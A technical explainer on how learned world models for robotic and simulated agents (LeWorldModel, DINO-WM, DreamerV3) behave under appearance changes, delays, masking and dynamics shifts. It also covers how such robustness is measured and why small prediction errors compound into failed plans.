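# Robustness of learned world models to distribution shift, delayed actions and missing observations

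## What is a learned world model, and where can disturbances enter?

A world model predicts how an environment will change in response to an agent's actions. A learned world model is a neural network that learns to make these predictions from recorded experience, usually camera images and the actions that a robot or simulated agent took between them. The agent can use the model to compare possible actions before taking any of them. Control engineers have used predictive models since the 1960s and 1970s, but they mostly wrote the equations by hand or built a simulator, as Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues recount in *stable-worldmodel* (2026). A neural network replaces that manual work, but nothing guarantees its predictions under distribution shift, which means any difference between the conditions of training and those of use.

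The benchmark task Push-T is a convenient example. The agent, a blue dot on a flat surface, must push a T-shaped block to a target position and orientation without grasping it. The physical counterpart is a robot arm that slides a block across a table to a marked spot while a camera records the scene. Push-T is simple but still in use. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (October 2026) includes it among its four tasks.

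### The encoder and the predictor

Most world models have two core parts. The encoder turns an observation $o_t$, such as the camera image at time step $t$, into a latent state $z_t$, a compact list of numbers that describes the scene. The predictor takes a latent state and an action $a_t$ and outputs an estimate of the next latent state. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, write the pair as

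$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t)$$

where the hat marks a prediction. Their encoder condenses an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 192 numbers, which a small final layer then projects into the latent space. To look further ahead, the planner feeds each prediction back into the predictor along with the next action. Such a chain of predictions is a rollout, and errors can grow along it.

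Training adjusts both networks to shrink the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the one that the encoder produces from the next image. An encoder could meet this objective perfectly by mapping every image to the same numbers, but the model would then be useless for planning. LeWorldModel avoids this collapse with a penalty that pushes the latent states towards a spread-out Gaussian distribution. DINO-WM, a related model, uses a fixed, ready-made image encoder and trains only the predictor. Dreamer, a family of agents described below, trains a decoder to rebuild the image from the latent state. The choice affects what the latent state retains. For example, a model trained to rebuild the whole image will tend to keep the colour of the table, whether or not colour matters for pushing.

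### Partial observability

A single image of the table leaves things out. It shows where the block is but not how fast it is sliding or how much it weighs, and the arm may hide a corner. The standard mathematical description of this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At every moment the environment is in some state. Each action moves it, partly by chance, to a new state. The agent never receives the state itself, only an observation that depends on it, and a reward measures progress on the task. In the notation of Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, with the symbols for different environments and tasks left out,

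$$s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad o_t \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

The first expression is the transition, in which the next state $s_{t+1}$ is drawn at random with probabilities that depend on the current state and action, and on nothing earlier (this is what "Markov" means). In the second, the observation is drawn at random with probabilities that depend on the current state. The agent needs a policy, a rule that gives a probability for each action $a_t$ given the history $h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t)$. The best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards $r(s_t, a_t)$.

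Because the state is hidden, the most an agent can have is a belief state $b_t$: a probability $b_t(s)$ for every possible state $s$, given everything received so far. If the transition and observation probabilities are known, two alternating calculations keep the belief state up to date. The prediction step carries the old belief forward through the transition, before the new image counts for anything:

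$$\bar b_t(s) = \int p(s \mid x, a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(x)\, dx$$

The integral runs over every state $x$ in which the environment may have been one step earlier. The result, $\bar b_t$, is the prior. The update step then multiplies the prior by the probability of the new image under each state, and rescales so that the total is one:

$$b_t(s) \propto p(o_t \mid s)\, \bar b_t(s)$$

This gives the posterior. Suppose the prediction step yields a probability of 0.7 that the last push slid the block straight ahead and 0.3 that it turned the block. The arm covers most of the block, but the visible edge would be four times as likely to appear as it does if the block had turned. The update multiplies 0.3 by 4 to get 1.2, so the probability that the block turned rises to 1.2 / (0.7 + 1.2), or about 0.63. If no image had arrived, the belief would have stayed at the prior, and the next prediction step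 would have started from there.

A world model constructs its latent state from observations and actions. This latent state is distinct from the true state $s_t$, and Zhu stresses that the two need not correspond one to one. At best, a latent state that draws on the history approximates the belief state, or at least the part of it that matters for decisions. LeWorldModel's predictor uses a short history, which in Push-T is the last three encoded images. Dreamer carries a memory forward indefinitely.

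### The recurrent state-space model

That memory sits in the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced for an agent named PlaNet. The version in DreamerV3, the third Dreamer agent, comes from Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. Three equations define how its latent state evolves:

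$$h_t = f_\phi(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

$$\hat z_t \sim p_\phi(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

$$z_t \sim q_\phi(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is a learned summary of the history rather than the raw history itself, and $\phi$ stands for the weights of the networks. The first equation is deterministic. In it, a recurrent network combines the previous summary, the previous random part $z_{t-1}$ and the last action into a new summary. The second equation is the prior, a distribution over the random part given only the summary. The third is the posterior, a distribution over the random part that the encoder computes from the summary and the current image. *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) describes DreamerV3 in these terms, with the dynamics predictor supplying the prior and the encoder the posterior. The pair $(h_t, z_t)$ is the full latent state, from which other small networks predict the reward,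 the image and whether the episode continues.

The design combines deterministic and random parts because each has weaknesses on its own. A purely deterministic model can represent only one future, even when several are possible, as when a block is pushed on its edge. A planner can also easily exploit the model's inaccuracies. A purely random model can represent many futures but has trouble carrying information over many steps, because all of that information has to pass through repeated sampling, which can lose some of it.

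Training ties the prior to the posterior through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. One loss term moves the prior towards the posterior, so that the model learns to predict what the next image will reveal. A second term, with a tenth of the weight, moves the posterior towards the prior and so favours latent states that are easy to predict. Both terms stop affecting training once the divergence falls below a small threshold, so training can focus on images and rewards. While the agent is running, the same divergence is called surprise, and it is large when an observation contradicts the prediction.

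*Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Observations via World Models* (Karamzade, Kalsi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two modes of operation. In interaction mode, real observations keep correcting the latent state through the posterior. In imagination mode there are no observations, so each step samples from the prior. LeWorldModel has no such correction. When new images arrive, it restarts planning from their encodings and does not weigh them against the earlier prediction. A misleading image therefore affects the plan directly, whereas in an RSSM the summary $h_t$ offers at least some counterweight.

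### Planning at run time and training in imagination

Agents use world models in two main ways. Model predictive control (MPC) searches for a good action sequence while the agent is running, executes the first part, and then searches again. In LeWorldModel, the user specifies the task with a picture of the goal, such as the block on its mark. The encoder turns the picture into a latent state $z_g$, and MPC searches for actions that minimize the squared distance between $z_g$ and the last latent state of the plan's rollout, $\lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2$, where $H$ is the number of predictions in the rollout. PlaNet instead scores a plan by the sum of its predicted rewards.

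The planner usually searches with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples plans and samples again near the best ones. In Push-T, LeWorldModel first draws 300 random plans from a Gaussian distribution. Each plan contains 25 actions, because it is five predictions long and each prediction spans five steps of the environment. Most of these plans would miss the block or knock it the wrong way, but a few would push it towards the target. The predictor rolls out all 300, and the planner keeps the 30 with the lowest cost. It then draws 300 new plans from a Gaussian with the mean and spread of those 30 plans' actions, so the next round searches more closely around what worked. After at most 30 rounds, and up to 9,000 rollouts, the final mean becomes the plan. It may not be the best plan available, and the search gets harder as the number of action dimensions grows.

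An agent's robustness depends a good deal on how much of its plan it executes before planning again. PlaNet plans 12 steps ahead but executes only the first action before replanning. LeWorldModel executes all 25 actions in its plan before planning again, so if someone bumps the table after the third action, the agent still carries out the remaining 22 as planned.

The second use is to train a policy on imagined rollouts, as Dreamer does. Training starts from latent states that the model computed from stored experience. At each of 16 steps, an actor network picks an action, the RSSM advances in imagination mode, and the reward predictor estimates the reward. A critic network estimates the rewards that would follow the last step. Training makes an action more likely if the imagined return exceeded the critic's estimate, and less likely if it fell short. In the real environment, DreamerV3 samples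 each action from the actor without lookahead.

DreamerV3's actor takes $h_t$ and $z_t$ as input, so the encoder and recurrent network still have to process every image and action after training. Maes and colleagues write that a finished policy trained in imagination no longer needs the world model, but for DreamerV3 this is true only of the rollouts. Both this kind of agent and an MPC agent are therefore exposed to bad observations. They differ more when the physics changes. An MPC agent uses its predictor in every search, so correcting the predictor improves the next plan. A policy trained in imagination has the old dynamics built into its weights and needs further training.

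### One control step, and where disturbances enter

*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) sorts disturbances by where they enter the loop between agent and environment. An observation disruptor changes what the agent receives, an action disruptor changes the action on its way to the environment, and an environment disruptor changes the transition or the reward. A finer division is useful for a world model because observation disturbances can reach different parts of the model. The table follows the order of one control step, and a prime marks a distribution that differs from the training distribution.

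| Disturbance | Undisturbed step | Disturbed step |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance change | $o_t \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t)$ | $o_t \sim p'(\cdot \mid s_t)$ |
| Observation masking | agent receives all of $o_t$ | agent receives part of $o_t$, or nothing |
| Observation delay of $d$ steps | agent receives $o_t$ | agent receives $o_{t-d}$ |
| Action delay of $k$ steps | environment executes $a_t$ | environment executes $a_{t-k}$ |
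| Dynamics change | $s_{t+1} \sim p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$ | $s_{t+1} \sim p'(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$ |

The step begins with the camera image. Repainting the table or switching on a lamp changes the encoder's input without changing where the block is or how it moves. The latent state may then be wrong before the model makes any prediction.

Masking removes information, as when a hand in front of the lens hides the block or a frame never arrives. If part of the image is missing, the posterior depends on the visible pixels and memory, and if the whole frame is missing, only the prior is available. In practice, masking and appearance changes overlap. The *stable-worldmodel* platform simulates occlusion by painting solid patches onto the image, and without a signal marking invalid pixels, an encoder processes a patch like any other object in the scene.

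Under an observation delay of $d$ steps, the image is complete and correct, but old. At time $t$ the posterior can describe only the state at time $t-d$. An agent that treats the image as current aims its push at where the block used to be. To estimate the current state, it has to roll the model forward through the $d$ actions it has taken since. Delay also fits poorly into the scheme of Gu and colleagues, who count it as an observation disturbance but define the disruptor as a function of the current state alone. Karamzade and colleagues describe how to formalize delay by defining the state of the process as the last $d+1$ states of the environment, of which the agent observes only the earliest. The delayed problem is then an ordinary POMDP, though a larger one.

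Next the agent computes its action. The time this takes is the inference latency, which adds a further delay if the block keeps sliding in the meantime. An action delay in the strict sense is the time between the agent's decision and the motors carrying it out. For example, the agent commands a push to the left while the arm is still carrying out the command from $k$ steps ago. The predictor can model a push to the left accurately and still be wrong about what happens next, because its input is not the action the arm is executing.

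Finally, the block moves. If it is heavier than the blocks in the training data, or the surface is more slippery, the true transition differs from the learned one. The image at the start of the step can look normal and the encoder can encode it correctly, but the rollout goes wrong. Some changes belong in two rows of the table. A larger block looks different and also turns differently when pushed, which is why *stable-worldmodel* lists geometric factors of variation (properties that an evaluator can change separately) alongside visual and physical ones.

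The agent cannot see which row applies. If the next image shows the block short of its predicted position, the block may be heavy, the command may have reached the motors late, or the image may be a few steps old.

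## How is robustness measured?

In the standard protocol, researchers train a world model under nominal conditions, meaning the ordinary version of the environment, and freeze its weights. They then change one factor of variation, such as the colour of the table, and let the agent attempt the task many times. They repeat this at several severities, such as increasingly heavy blocks or longer delays drawn from a chosen distribution, and compare the success rates with those of undisturbed runs. Because the researchers choose the disturbance, they know whether the agent faced a heavy block or a late command, which the agent cannot easily tell.

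These tests are closed-loop, meaning that each action changes what the agent observes next, so the agent can compound or correct its mistakes. An open-loop test only compares the model's predictions with the outcomes of fixed action sequences. It is easier to run and interpret, but it never exposes the agent to the consequences of its own errors.

### Scoring the loss

Suppose an agent succeeds in a share $S_0$ of undisturbed episodes and a share $S_1$ of disturbed ones. The two simplest scores are

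$$\text{absolute drop} = S_0 - S_1, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{S_1}{S_0}$$

An agent whose success rate falls from 90 to 60 percent has a drop of 30 points and a retention of 67 percent. An agent whose success rate falls from 30 to 10 percent has a smaller drop of 20 points, but it retains only 33 percent. An agent that never succeeds has a drop of zero. Both scores should therefore be reported with the success rates.

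Retention also breaks down when rewards can be negative. In Acrobot, a classic task in which the agent swings up a two-link pendulum, every step costs one point until the agent succeeds. An agent that takes 100 steps when undisturbed and 200 under a disturbance has returns of −100 and −200, so its "retention" is 2, as if it had improved. Normalised return fixes this by measuring from a floor:

$$\tilde R = \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{ref}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

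Here $R_{\text{random}}$ is the return of random actions and $R_{\text{ref}}$ is the return of a reference agent. If random actions take all 500 steps and the undisturbed agent is the reference, the normalised return falls from 1 to 0.75.

Normalised regret scores a single decision. One version of Reka's *WorldModelGym* (2026), a benchmark from an AI company, gives the world model a short history of frames and a menu of five action sequences, four of them similar and one random. The model predicts the total reward of each sequence, and a fixed rule picks the highest. The evaluator has already run all five in the real environment, so the cost of the choice is known:

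$$\text{normalised regret} = \frac{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{picked}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

In Reka's example, a robot arm must press a button. The best sequence scores 620, the three others that come near the button score 272, 265 and 211, and the random one scores 33. A model that picks the second-best sequence has a regret of (620 − 272) / (620 − 33), or 0.59. This is a high regret for a sequence that comes near the button, but it is fair because the arm hardly presses it.

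### The stable-worldmodel study

Maes and colleagues built the *stable-worldmodel* platform, released in May 2026, around the standard protocol. In Push-T, the evaluator can change the agent, the block, the background and the anchor, a green marker that shows the target position. The platform applies each change at the start of an episode and holds it fixed until the end, so flicker between frames cannot cause a failure. For environments whose internals the evaluator cannot edit, such as Atari games, the platform offers 11 wrappers that alter the finished image with effects such as noise, blur and solid patches. These wrappers can test appearance and masking but not physics, and none of them adds a delay.

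Each Push-T episode takes its start and goal from points 25 steps apart in one recorded trajectory, so the goal is reachable and a failure points to the model or the planner. The agent has 50 steps and carries out 25 actions before replanning, which lets it plan only twice, so the success rates are a poor guide to how well an agent that replanned at every step would recover.

The study compares LeWorldModel and DINO-WM with PLDM, a relative of LeWorldModel that uses more penalty terms to prevent collapse. On starts and goals from expert trajectories, the kind of data all three trained on, LeWorldModel succeeds in 94 percent of 50 episodes, DINO-WM in 92 percent and PLDM in 78 percent. TD-MPC2, an agent that plans with learned rewards and values, succeeds in 12 percent. Maes and colleagues suspect that its planner proposes actions unlike any in the dataset, whose outcomes the predictor then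 gets wrong. If so, the agent's own actions cause a distribution shift without any change to the environment.

Maes and colleagues then asked whether prediction error explains the failures. They ran 256 trajectories at each of four levels of shift: expert trajectories from the training set, held-out expert trajectories, random-policy trajectories, and random-policy trajectories with every factor changed at once. For each trajectory, they recorded the squared prediction error and whether planning succeeded. The error rose from level to level. Within each level, however, the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped for both LeWorldModel and PLDM, so the error alone could not separate successes from failures.

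Maes and colleagues infer that unfamiliar inputs, rather than the size of the error, drive the failures. Their plots partly support this, since they show that no threshold on the error would mark a plan as safe. But inputs become less familiar and errors grow together from one level to the next, so comparing levels cannot show which of the two causes the failures.

**One factor at a time.** The next test changes a single factor. The figures are success rates in percent.

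| Factor changed | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20 |
| Anchor colour | 14 | 10 | 20 |
| Agent colour | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Block colour | 22 | 18 | 18 |
| Canvas colour | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Anchor size | 26 | 18 | 14 |
| Agent size | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| Block size | 20 | 18 | 16 |
| Anchor angle | 20 | 24 | 12 |
| Agent angle | 14 | 22 | 12 |
| Anchor position | 32 | 18 | 4 |
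| Agent shape | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Block shape | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| Agent velocity | 16 | 16 | 14 |

Which model is the most robust depends on the score. Three rows are enough to show it, with LeWorldModel's figure first in each pair and DINO-WM's second:

| Factor changed | Success (%) | Drop (points) | Retention (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canvas colour | 6 / 10 | 44.8 / 10 | 12 / 50 |
| Block colour | 22 / 18 | 28.8 / 2 | 43 / 90 |
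| Agent size | 22 / 4 | 28.8 / 16 | 43 / 20 |

With a new canvas colour, DINO-WM is ahead on all three scores, although it was far behind before the change. With a new block colour, LeWorldModel succeeds more often, but DINO-WM has higher retention. With a new agent size, DINO-WM has the smaller drop but also the lower retention. Its drop cannot exceed 20 points because its success rate was only 20% before the change.

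Even in the row without a changed factor, both models score far below the 94 and 92 percent they reached in the first comparison. According to a caption in the appendix, the factor test takes its starts and goals from random-policy trajectories. That row is therefore already at the third of the four levels of shift, and every other row adds a second disturbance. The change of trajectories alone lowers LeWorldModel's score by about 43 points and DINO-WM's by 72. Maes and colleagues do not explain why DINO-WM loses so much more.

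The choice of baseline can reverse which model retains more of its performance, even when the test results are the same. Averaged over the 13 changed factors, LeWorldModel succeeds in 18.6 percent of episodes and DINO-WM in 12.9 percent. Relative to the random-policy row, DINO-WM retains 65 percent of its performance and LeWorldModel 37 percent. Relative to the expert figures, LeWorldModel retains 20 percent and DINO-WM 14 percent. The expert baseline is better for estimating how much performance a deployed agent would lose, and the random-policy baseline is better for isolating the effect of a colour. Neither table includes an agent that acts at random, so it is unknown how far these scores are above chance.

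Maes and colleagues don't say how many episodes they used for each row of the factor test. Their first comparison uses 50 episodes and the four-level test uses 256. The success rates in every row with a changed factor are multiples of 2 percent, which fits 50 episodes, while 50.8 percent fits 130 successes out of 256. If the changed rows did use 50 episodes, the canvas row compares three successes for LeWorldModel with five for DINO-WM. The 95 percent confidence intervals (by Wilson's method, which suits small counts) would then be 2 to 16 percent for LeWorldModel and 4 to 21 percent for DINO-WM, too wide to show which model does better.

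LeWorldModel's collapse is clear, since the interval for its starting point is 45 to 57 percent. DINO-WM's fall from 20 to 10 percent could be due to chance, because with 50 episodes in each condition, the interval for the difference runs from a loss of 24 points to a gain of 4. Ratios are even less certain. DINO-WM's retention of 50 percent has an interval of roughly 18 to 136 percent, and LeWorldModel's 12 percent has one of roughly 4 to 36 percent. These intervals cover only chance variation among episodes, not differences between training runs. The broad finding still holds, because LeWorldModel and PLDM fall by about 19 points or more in every row except PLDM with a new agent shape, at 52 percent. The data do not support most fine distinctions between models or factors.

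The factor test uses one setting per factor, so it cannot distinguish a gradual decline from a sudden drop. Two other tests in the study vary the severity of the change. In one, the evaluator adds increasing numbers of distractor squares to the image. The models tolerate a few, then fail quickly as the number grows, in a curve that Maes and colleagues describe as quadratic. In the other, the background moves away from white around the colour wheel. LeWorldModel's success stays high near white and for greens, which resemble the anchor it trained with, and collapses for strong reds, blues and purples. A test at a single shade would therefore have overstated or understated the model's robustness, depending on whether the shade was green or red.

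### Measures that separate the model from the planner

A success rate measures the encoder, predictor, planner and replanning schedule together. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an eight-level ladder for sorting out what other measures can establish.

| Level | Question | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Does the output look real? | Image-quality scores |
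| L1 | Does it match recorded futures? | Squared error |
| L2 | Does it fit the instruction and scene? | Judgements by a vision-language model |
| L3 | Does it obey intuitive physics? | Physics questions, depth and contact checks |
| L4 | Do different actions have the right different effects? | Action-sensitivity tests |
| L5 | Are rewards and outcomes right? | Reward or value error |
| L6 | Does the model rank policies correctly? | Correlation with real returns |
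| L7 | Does using the model improve decisions? | Planning success, gain over a baseline |

On this view, the first four levels are diagnostics, L4 is the first real test of a model meant for control, and the top three give the most direct evidence. A model can do poorly at L0 and well at L7, because a planner does not need realistic images. L7 is the hardest level to interpret because so many components affect the result. Yu and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring the exploitability gap, which is the return the model predicts for the policy optimized inside it minus the return that policy achieves in reality. A large positive gap means the optimizer has found plans that work only in the model.

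*SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2025) is a pure case of L1, with no planner and no reward. It gives a model ten real states, has it predict the next 90 from the actions alone, and reports the squared error. The results show clearly which architecture suits which physics. For instance, a model built on differential equations has by far the lowest error on a rotating body and the highest on the Atari game Pong. The test does not show whether any of these errors would spoil a plan.

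**Latent rollout consistency.** A comparison like this needs access to the true state, and a latent model predicts something else. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, therefore compare the model with its own encoder:

$$\mathrm{LRC}(H) = R^2(z_H, \hat z_H)$$

Here $\hat z_H$ is the final latent state of an $H$-step rollout, and $z_H$ is the latent state that the model infers from the real observations under the same actions. The score is 100 percent for perfect agreement and about zero for a model that does no better than guessing the average.

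Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured the consistency of DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple control tasks. In CartPole, a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. Given one image and the true velocities, TD-MPC2 has a consistency of 5 percent after 30 steps but still earns a reward of 865, close to the 878 it earns with the full state as input. With the same input, LeWorldModel has a consistency of 94 percent but earns only 195. TD-MPC2 also learns a policy and a value function from rewards, and these may make up for its bad rollouts. LeWorldModel relies on its rollouts alone, and 30 accurate steps cover less than a second, which is shorter than the swing. The mismatch between consistency and reward may also be somewhat exaggerated, because consistency was measured on random actions, while the reward comes from states that the trained agent visits.

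This score is useful for studying robustness because it can show whether a failure started in the rollout. However, both sides of the comparison come from the same encoder, so an encoder that consistently misreads a repainted table could still score well. A collapsed model could also score well, because its latent states can be easy to predict. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also train a small network to predict positions and velocities from the latent state.

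**Coupled rollouts.** The other version of Reka's *WorldModelGym* still uses the real environment but removes the planner. It uses a frozen policy that was trained on the real environment. The policy first plays normally and earns an average return $R_1$. In a second run, its actions still go to the real environment, but it receives images that the world model predicts from those actions. The score is the retention $R_2 / R_1$, where $R_2$ is the real return in the second run.

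In an environment with chance events, the model may predict a possible future that does not occur. The evaluator therefore re-anchors the model at fixed intervals by giving it the real observations up to that point, so that it can correct its latent state. The policy still receives only predictions. Lengthening the interval until retention falls tests robustness, because it indicates how long an agent could work without a camera.

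An agent trained in imagination can learn to avoid situations where its model is wrong, which keeps its return high even though the model is poor. Using a fixed policy prevents this. Reka also notes that the test needs one model prediction per real step, while a sampling planner needs roughly 10,000 candidate rollouts per decision, and that the test also works with video models, which have no latent cost to plan with. However, the policy learned from real images, so it may fail when the predicted images are blurred, even if every object is in the right place.

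The menu of five sequences described earlier avoids that problem because no policy has to use observations. But it is open-loop, which Reka states as a limit. Neither version disturbs the environment, so to measure robustness, an evaluator would have to run the benchmark twice, for example with normal and doubled friction, and compare the scores.

**Gain over the same agent without a model.** *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares the same agent's task performance with and without a world model, a control that Push-T studies lack. The difference is the model's contribution. When the agent has a model, it proposes several plans, the model generates a video of each, and the agent chooses or revises a plan before acting and repeating the process. The four types of task are recognizing a half-hidden object (551 episodes), navigating to the place shown in a picture (144),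 answering questions about a building (184) and manipulating objects with a robot arm (four tasks, 50 episodes each).

The best world model for recognition raises success from 50 to 65 percent, and the best one for navigation raises it from 35 to 47 percent. On the robot arm, the same base agent improves only from 44.5 to 46.5 percent, a difference of four episodes out of 200, but a weaker base policy gains about 20 points. The value of a world model thus depends on how good the base policy's proposals are, and a disturbance that worsens the proposals could be mistaken for a failure of the world model.

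Zhang and colleagues also found that controllability predicted success, while how good the video looked did not. They measure controllability by the similarity between predicted and real images after the agent's actions, so it is in effect a measure of prediction accuracy.

### Is prediction accuracy a poor guide to planning?

The results so far seem to conflict on whether a model's accuracy is related to task performance. Error did not separate good from bad plans in Push-T, and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards with bad rollouts, but image accuracy tracked success in *World-in-World*. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also have evidence that accuracy affects performance causally. When they gave a planner the true simulator as its model and added noise to the simulated transitions, both consistency and reward fell.

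Comparing whole agents causes much of the confusion. A different model leads the planner to different candidate plans and takes the agent to different states, so a higher success rate may reflect a luckier search. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) removed these differences by having every model choose from the same plans. At each state, they froze the planner's final batch of candidates, drew 128 of them and executed each one in the simulator to find its outcome.

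Continued training with three different recipes reduced prediction error in all 18 cases, which covered LeWorldModel on four tasks and DINO-WM on two. The error fell by up to 30 percent on the test states, but the choices based on the predictions improved much less evenly. On the states used for development, error fell by 23 percent both for DINO-WM on Push-T and for LeWorldModel on a cube-moving task. On fresh test states, the training closed 57 percent of the gap between the choices based on DINO-WM's predictions and those that perfect predictions would have led to. For LeWorldModel, it closed 8 percent of the gap, which is within the noise.

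The reason is that a planner only compares. Suppose three plans have true costs of 1, 2 and 3. A model that predicts 11, 12 and 13 is wrong by 10 every time and still picks the best plan. A model that predicts 1.6, 1.5 and 3 is almost right and picks the wrong one. Lu and colleagues call the harmful part of the error the decision-relevant residual. It is what remains after the best possible shift and rescaling of the predicted costs $\hat c_k$ towards the true costs $c_k$:

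$$\mathrm{DRR} = \inf_{a>0,\,b}\ \max_k \left| a \hat c_k + b - c_k \right|$$

They prove that the chosen plan's true latent cost exceeds the lowest available by at most twice this amount. In practice they use a version that equals $\sqrt{1-\rho_s^2}$ when $\rho_s$, the correlation between predicted and true costs at a state, is positive, and 1 otherwise. In the example, this version is 0 for the first model and 0.55 for the second.

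Across the 18 cases, the reduction in this residual had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the improvement in choices, compared with 0.61 for the reduction in squared error. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two orderings agree completely.) So squared error was a mediocre but not useless guide. With 18 cases from only six pairs of model and task, the size of the residual's advantage over squared error is uncertain. A rough 95 percent interval for the 0.61 runs from 0.2 to above 0.8.

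Another result from the same paper shows that prediction accuracy matters a great deal, although an average over all predictions is a bad way to measure the accuracy that affects planning. For the original models, wrong predictions caused most of the bad choices. In 28 to 94 percent of states, depending on the task, the model chose a poor plan but would have chosen a nearly optimal one with perfect predictions. In at most 20 percent of states, even perfect predictions led to a poor choice, because the latent distance to the goal was misleading.

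Better choices also do not guarantee more success in the closed loop. The DINO-WM model that closed 57 percent of the gap had little room to improve on Push-T, and its success rate went from 91 to 90 percent, a change within the noise. LeWorldModel went from 88 to 89.6 percent. It reached 92 percent only when the planner averaged the standardized costs of three separately trained copies and added a penalty for disagreement. One copy with three times as many samples reached 89.3 percent, so the extra computation alone does not explain the gain. Lu and colleagues ran all these tests without changing the scene or the physics. It is still unknown whether the residual also predicts which disturbances will make a plan fail, but their method of fixed candidates could test this directly.

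## Why does a small prediction error become a failed plan?

Lu and colleagues traced most of the bad choices in their tests to wrong predictions, but even a small error can spoil a plan. Errors can grow over a rollout. A planner can favor the actions whose outcomes the model gets wrong. A model trained on an expert's recordings can predict them well without using the actions. All three problems can occur without a disturbance, though changes such as a heavier block or a repainted table can make them worse.

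### Errors grow along a rollout

Let $f(s,a)$ be the true next state and $\hat f(s,a)$ the model's prediction of it. To keep the algebra short, assume that chance plays no part and that the model predicts the state itself. The one-step error $e$ is the largest distance between $\hat f(s,a)$ and $f(s,a)$ when both start from the same state. The sensitivity $L$ describes how far the model can spread two nearby starting points apart. Mathematicians call it the Lipschitz constant, which *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) defines as the largest value of a ratio:

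$$L = \sup_{a,\; x \neq y} \frac{\lVert \hat f(x,a) - \hat f(y,a) \rVert}{\lVert x - y \rVert}$$

Now let $e_h$ be the distance between the predicted state $\hat s_h$ and the true state $s_h$ after $h$ predictions, starting from $e_0 = 0$. The next prediction stretches the existing gap by a factor of at most $L$ and adds a new error of at most $e$:

$$e_{h+1} \le \lVert \hat f(\hat s_h,a_h) - \hat f(s_h,a_h) \rVert + \lVert \hat f(s_h,a_h) - f(s_h,a_h) \rVert \le L e_h + e$$

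So $e_1 \le e$, $e_2 \le e + Le$, $e_3 \le e + Le + L^2e$, and after $H$ predictions the terms form a geometric series:

$$e_H \le e\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = e\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

If $L$ is exactly 1, the errors simply add up to $eH$. With a one-step error of 0.01, the bound comes to:

| Sensitivity $L$ | After 20 predictions | After 40 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
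| 1.1 | 0.57 | 4.43 |

When $L$ is below 1, old errors fade and the total never exceeds $e/(1-L)$, here 0.1, but when $L$ is above 1, the total grows exponentially. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derives a multi-step bound from the same two quantities for models that predict probabilities, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still explains compounding error this way.

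In Push-T, the sensitivity depends on where the agent is. While the agent crosses empty table, a one-millimetre error stays about the same size. At a corner of the block, the same error can determine whether the push turns the block or misses it. The bound has to assume the worst sensitivity everywhere, so it usually overestimates the error. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan et al., 2026) reports that LeWorldModel's mean squared error on Push-T grows from 0.0074 after one prediction to 0.167 after five. The square root of that error grows by a factor of about 4.7, close to the factor of 5 that results when errors simply add up.

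$H$ is the number of predictions in a plan, not the number of steps in the whole task, because replanning starts a new rollout. An observation delay adds predictions at the start of the rollout.

### The planner selects the model's mistakes

The bound applies to any given sequence of actions, but a planner selects sequences for their low predicted cost. The predicted cost can be low because the plan is good or because the model underestimates the true cost, and the search favours both kinds of plan.

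Suppose that 300 plans are equally good, and that the model's errors about their costs are independent and Gaussian with mean zero. If the planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, that prediction will be too low by an average of about 2.9 standard deviations of the error, even though the model is unbiased across all plans. With 9,000 plans, the average is about 3.8.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) puts this in terms of rankings. Write $J_T(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the true transitions $T$, and $J_{\hat T}(\pi)$ for its expected return under the model's transitions $\hat T$. The model is exploitable if there are two policies for which

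$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi') > J_{\hat T}(\pi)$$

The paper proves that, among all policies that may change over time, such a pair always exists unless the model ranks every policy exactly as reality does, or all policies have the same value in the model or in reality. The practical risk may be small, because the definition counts even reversals that lose almost no value and does not require that a planner would ever find the pair. The paper therefore also introduces a version of the definition with a tolerance, and derives a planning horizon within which exploitation under that version cannot occur.

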